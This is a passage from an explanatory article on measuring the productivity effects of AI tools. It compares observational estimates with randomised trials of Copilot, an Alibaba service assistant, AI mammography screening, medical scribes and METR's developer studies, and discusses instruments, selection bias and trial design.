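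The team also made predictions for seven trials that had no results yet. Six of them now have results. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the first treatment.

| Trial | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted | Trial result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) |
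| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) |

SOUL is the most impressive case, because adjustment removed a very large bias and the trial was precise enough to confirm it. PRONOUNCE stopped early, and its interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. GRADE and COBRRA-VTE differ from the predictions by more than chance would normally explain, even though the team had classed its imitation of COBRRA-VTE as close. Copying a trial's design therefore makes a right answer more likely but does not guarantee it.

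A wider review found weaker agreement. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations, whose results had a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close imitations. The imitations' estimated ratios averaged 0.97 times the trials', but this was because errors in the two directions balanced. In 17% of the pairs, the imitation's ratio was less than 0.70 times or more than 1.43 times the trial's. The researchers who made the imitations already knew the trials' results, and some may not have published imitations that failed.

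A study of AI users and non-users probably resembles the advertising case more than the best drug comparisons. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs often has little reason to expect one patient to do better than another. By contrast, developers know what the day's work is when they decide whether to open a coding assistant, much as Facebook's auction uses signs that somebody is about to buy. Comparing two similar assistants avoids part of this problem, as long as people do not choose them for different kinds of task.

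### Three trials of Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials of a coding assistant, along with a non-random estimate from the same data. It combines trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The tool was the version of GitHub Copilot available in 2022 and 2023, which suggested code as developers typed. A lottery determined who had access at Microsoft and Accenture, and which teams had access first at the manufacturer.

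A lottery can assign access to a tool, but it cannot make people use it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing those who signed up with everybody else would bring back the selection that the lottery had removed. Cui and colleagues therefore used random access as an instrument for use. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

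effect of use = (mean output with access − mean output without) ÷ (share using the tool with access − share using it without)

The top line compares everyone in the groups the lottery created, including people who ignored the offer, so it has no selection bias. The bottom line scales that result up because only some people changed their behaviour.

The invented company, for example, invited half its developers, chosen by lottery, to a demonstration of the tool. In the busy group, 90% of those invited and 60% of those not invited use the tool. In the less busy group, the shares are 35% and 5%.

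- Use: 57% of invited developers and 27% of the others, a gap of 30 points
- Output: 4.425 merged changes a week for invited developers and 4.095 for the others, a gap of 0.33
- Effect of use: 0.33 ÷ 0.30 = 1.1

This is the true average effect, and calculating it requires no record of workload. An instrument like the invitation is useful for creating a comparison but harmful as a covariate. When the company added the invitation to the propensity score, the biased estimate rose from 3.74 to 4.06.

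The estimate equals the ATE only because the invitation persuaded 30% of both groups. If it had persuaded only busy developers, the estimate would have been 2. An instrument gives the effect on the people whose use it changes, called the local average treatment effect. This method also requires that the invitation never discourages anyone from using the tool, and that it affects output only through use. The second condition is doubtful at Accenture, which also asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot. A manager who pays closer attention to a team may raise its output whether or not the team uses Copilot.

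Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. They gave more weight to weeks in which random assignment made a larger difference to Copilot use. Without this weighting, the estimate in their supplement is 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1. Adding a fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned after layoffs, lowers the main estimate to 21.3%. Copilot probably helped these developers, but the trials did not measure the size of the effect precisely.

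The non-random estimate from the same data uses difference-in-differences, without propensity weights.

| Company | Non-random estimate (standard error) | Estimate from random access (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.6% (2.5) | 27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | 52.7% (9.5) | 17.9% (18.7) |
| Manufacturer | 1.7% (2.5) | 54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | 6.2% (1.7) | 26.1% (10.3) |

If eager and productive developers adopt first, the non-random estimate should be too high. It was higher than the randomised estimate only at Accenture, and that result depends heavily on the choice of model. Developers there completed an average of 0.13 pull requests a week before the trial, and a model better suited to such small counts reduces the 52.7% estimate to 22.5%. At Microsoft, the non-random estimate was much lower than the randomised one.

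The gaps between the columns are not a clean measure of bias, because the combined non-random estimate lies just inside the interval around the randomised one and the columns describe different people. The first covers everyone who adopted Copilot, and the second covers those whom the offer persuaded to adopt it. The table does show that a small standard error can be misleading. Somebody with only the first column would report a gain of 6.2% and rule out anything above 10%, which the trials do not justify.

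The trials also offer a rough check on the later GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, which estimated that code suggestions raised commits by 36%. In the three-company trials, commits rose by 13.6%, with an interval from about −6% to 33%. The 36% estimate is just outside that interval, but subtracting the burst of activity among GitHub Pro subscribers lowers it to 22%, which is inside. This is some support for making the subtraction, although the populations differ.

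### A case where weaker workers chose the tool

Selection can also bias a comparison against the tool. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. A lottery gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents who had received lower ratings and taken longer over their chats used the assistant more. A plain comparison of users and non-users would therefore tend to make the assistant look less helpful than it was.

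Access to the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9%. Agents used its suggestions in about 29% of chats on an average day, and with access as an instrument, the estimated reduction for full use is 27.6%. Ni and colleagues also checked whether access affected agents who did not use the assistant. They found no significant change in the results of the 17.9% of agents who had access but never used it.

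The trial also shows why an effect on willing users may not apply to everyone else. When the best-rated fifth of agents had the assistant, their customer ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. A company that made the assistant compulsory because of the average gain would also be requiring it for the agents it suits least.

### PRAIM and the MASAI trial

PRAIM, the German mammography study, did not randomise women, but a Swedish trial called MASAI tested a similar idea by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial's cancer detection results in 2025.

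| | PRAIM, weighted | MASAI, randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Increase in detection (95% interval) | 17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) | 29% (9 to 51) |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |

Both studies found more cancers with AI and only small changes in recalls. Before weighting, PRAIM showed only 8% more cancers, so the weights moved its estimate of detection towards the trial's. This is some evidence that adjusting for the AI's "normal" tag and for the team of radiologists corrected a bias. The recall figures do not add to this evidence, because the trial's increase of about 8% is slightly closer to PRAIM's unweighted increase of 16% than to its weighted decrease of 2.5%.

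Chance could explain the remaining gap between 17.6% and 29%, because dividing the trial's ratio by PRAIM's gives 1.10, with an interval of about 0.90 to 1.33. The treatments also differed. In MASAI, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas for them. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination, and in most of the AI group only one of them used the AI viewer. One would therefore expect a smaller effect in PRAIM even if its weights were perfect, so the gap is not evidence of bias. The trial is also too imprecise, and its treatment too different, to show that PRAIM's 17.6% is right.

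Later MASAI results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, include an outcome that matters more to women, the rate of cancers that develop between screenings. This rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. PRAIM's published results do not include the rate of cancers between screenings.

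### Scribes

For AI scribes, the closest comparison is a trial at UCLA Health, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla's scribe (interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a drop that chance could explain.

The weighted study in Chicago found a larger reduction, 15.9%, but it excluded clinicians who enrolled and never used the scribe. The UCLA trial analysed everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, and physicians used Nabla in only about 30% of visits. If the scribe saved no time in the other visits, it saved about 32% in the visits where physicians used it. The Chicago estimate implies a similar saving per visit. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how each study counted partial use.

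Rotenstein and colleagues estimated a saving of 10.0% without randomisation, counting every clinician with access. That is close to the trial's figure for Nabla and well above its figure for DAX Copilot. Because results differed this much between two products in one trial, a trial of one scribe cannot show whether a weighted estimate for another is biased.

### When people avoid the lottery

Randomisation removes selection only among the people and tasks that enter the trial. METR's trials of coding tools show how much this limit can matter. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

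METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR therefore thinks the true time saved is probably larger than its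 estimates.

In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on each of 60 tasks and 5 hours on each of the other 40, so the average saving is (60 × 1 + 40 × 5) ÷ 100 = 2.6 hours. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 70 is (60 × 1 + 10 × 5) ÷ 70 = 1.6 hours. Randomising AI use across those 70 tasks gives the right estimate for them, but it underestimates the average saving across all 100 tasks by 1 hour.

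Weighting could correct this if the developer had recorded all 100 tasks. A quarter of the tasks that suit AI entered the trial, so each would get a weight of 4:

(60 × 1 + 10 × 4 × 5) ÷ (60 + 10 × 4) = 2.6

But the weight of 4 depends on knowing that there were 40 such tasks. If nobody recorded the withheld ones, the trial's data look the same whether the developer held back none of them, 30 or 300. Correcting for this requires the probability that a task entered the trial. The propensity score for using AI does not help, because the coin toss fixed it at 0.5 for every task that did enter. If the developer had held back all 40, even a complete list would not be enough, because the trial would contain no tasks of that kind to weight.

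In a future trial, developers could log every task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI, before deciding which tasks to submit. Weighting would then assume that, among tasks with similar forecasts, the choice to submit is unrelated to the time AI actually saves.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This problem is easier to study, because METR has a description of each unfinished task. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken, and weighting on covariates can't correct that measurement error.

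METR is considering several changes, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials that give everyone the same fixed task, as in its later pilot comparing two AI models. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but METR expects even more developers would refuse to join.

The first trial's 19% slowdown does not directly contradict the gains in the studies that follow developers over time. METR measured hours per task, mostly on projects the developers already knew well, with the tools of early 2025. The other studies count commits or pull requests, and most of them cover other tools or later models. A developer could take longer on each task and still complete more tasks in a week by running several agents at once.

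### Randomising a tool that most people already use

When most people have a tool, a researcher can randomise encouragement to use it, such as training or a reminder, instead of access to it. In this encouragement design, everyone remains free to use the tool, and the encouragement serves as the instrument. Nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people have a reason to refuse to take part.

Encouragement can still raise adoption after everyone has access. At Accenture, 69% of developers in the treated group, who had received training, had adopted Copilot by April 2024, compared with 24% of the former control group, who had been free to use it for about four months. At Microsoft, where the encouragement was only a few emails, 76% of the treated group and 64% of the former control group had adopted it about nine months after everyone gained access.

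A smaller gap requires a larger trial, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors as well as the effect. The table compares each trial with one in which everyone follows their lottery assignment.

| Gap in use | Standard error | People needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 times | 1 times |
| 45 points (Accenture) | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
| 11.6 points (Microsoft) | 8.6 times | 74 times |

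If 90% of people already use AI, encouraging its use could raise adoption by at most 10 percentage points. Encouraging a use that is still uncommon, such as handing whole tasks to an agent, makes more sense. The trial would then estimate the effect of delegation on people whom the training persuades to delegate, rather than the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

In a staggered random rollout, everyone gets the tool eventually and a lottery decides the order. People still waiting serve as controls for those who already have it. Comparing the two groups within the same week removes the influence of anything that affects everyone at once, such as a holiday. Managers may accept this design more readily than a permanent control group, and a company that cannot train everybody in one week has to choose some order anyway. UW Health in Wisconsin used a staggered random rollout to introduce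 Abridge, the scribe in the Chicago study, to 66 clinicians.

The waiting period has to be long enough for the tool to make a difference. At the manufacturer in the Copilot trials, every team had access within about six weeks. The result has a standard error of 42.6 points, which makes it almost useless despite more than 3,000 developers taking part. A short rollout also cannot show the tool's effect once people have learned to use it well.

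A partial rollout of this kind can also test a weighted estimate. In the slides from the Margolis Institute, the RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes a similar method for drugs. Suppose a company randomises access in one division and finds a gain of 1.1 merged changes a week. Weighting the same division's records on who actually used the tool gives 1.5, which is 0.4 too high. In a second division without randomised access, weighting gives 1.8. If the error is the same there, the effect is about 1.4. The company cannot test that assumption, but it is more believable if the two divisions do similar work and their developers had similar reasons for taking up the tool.
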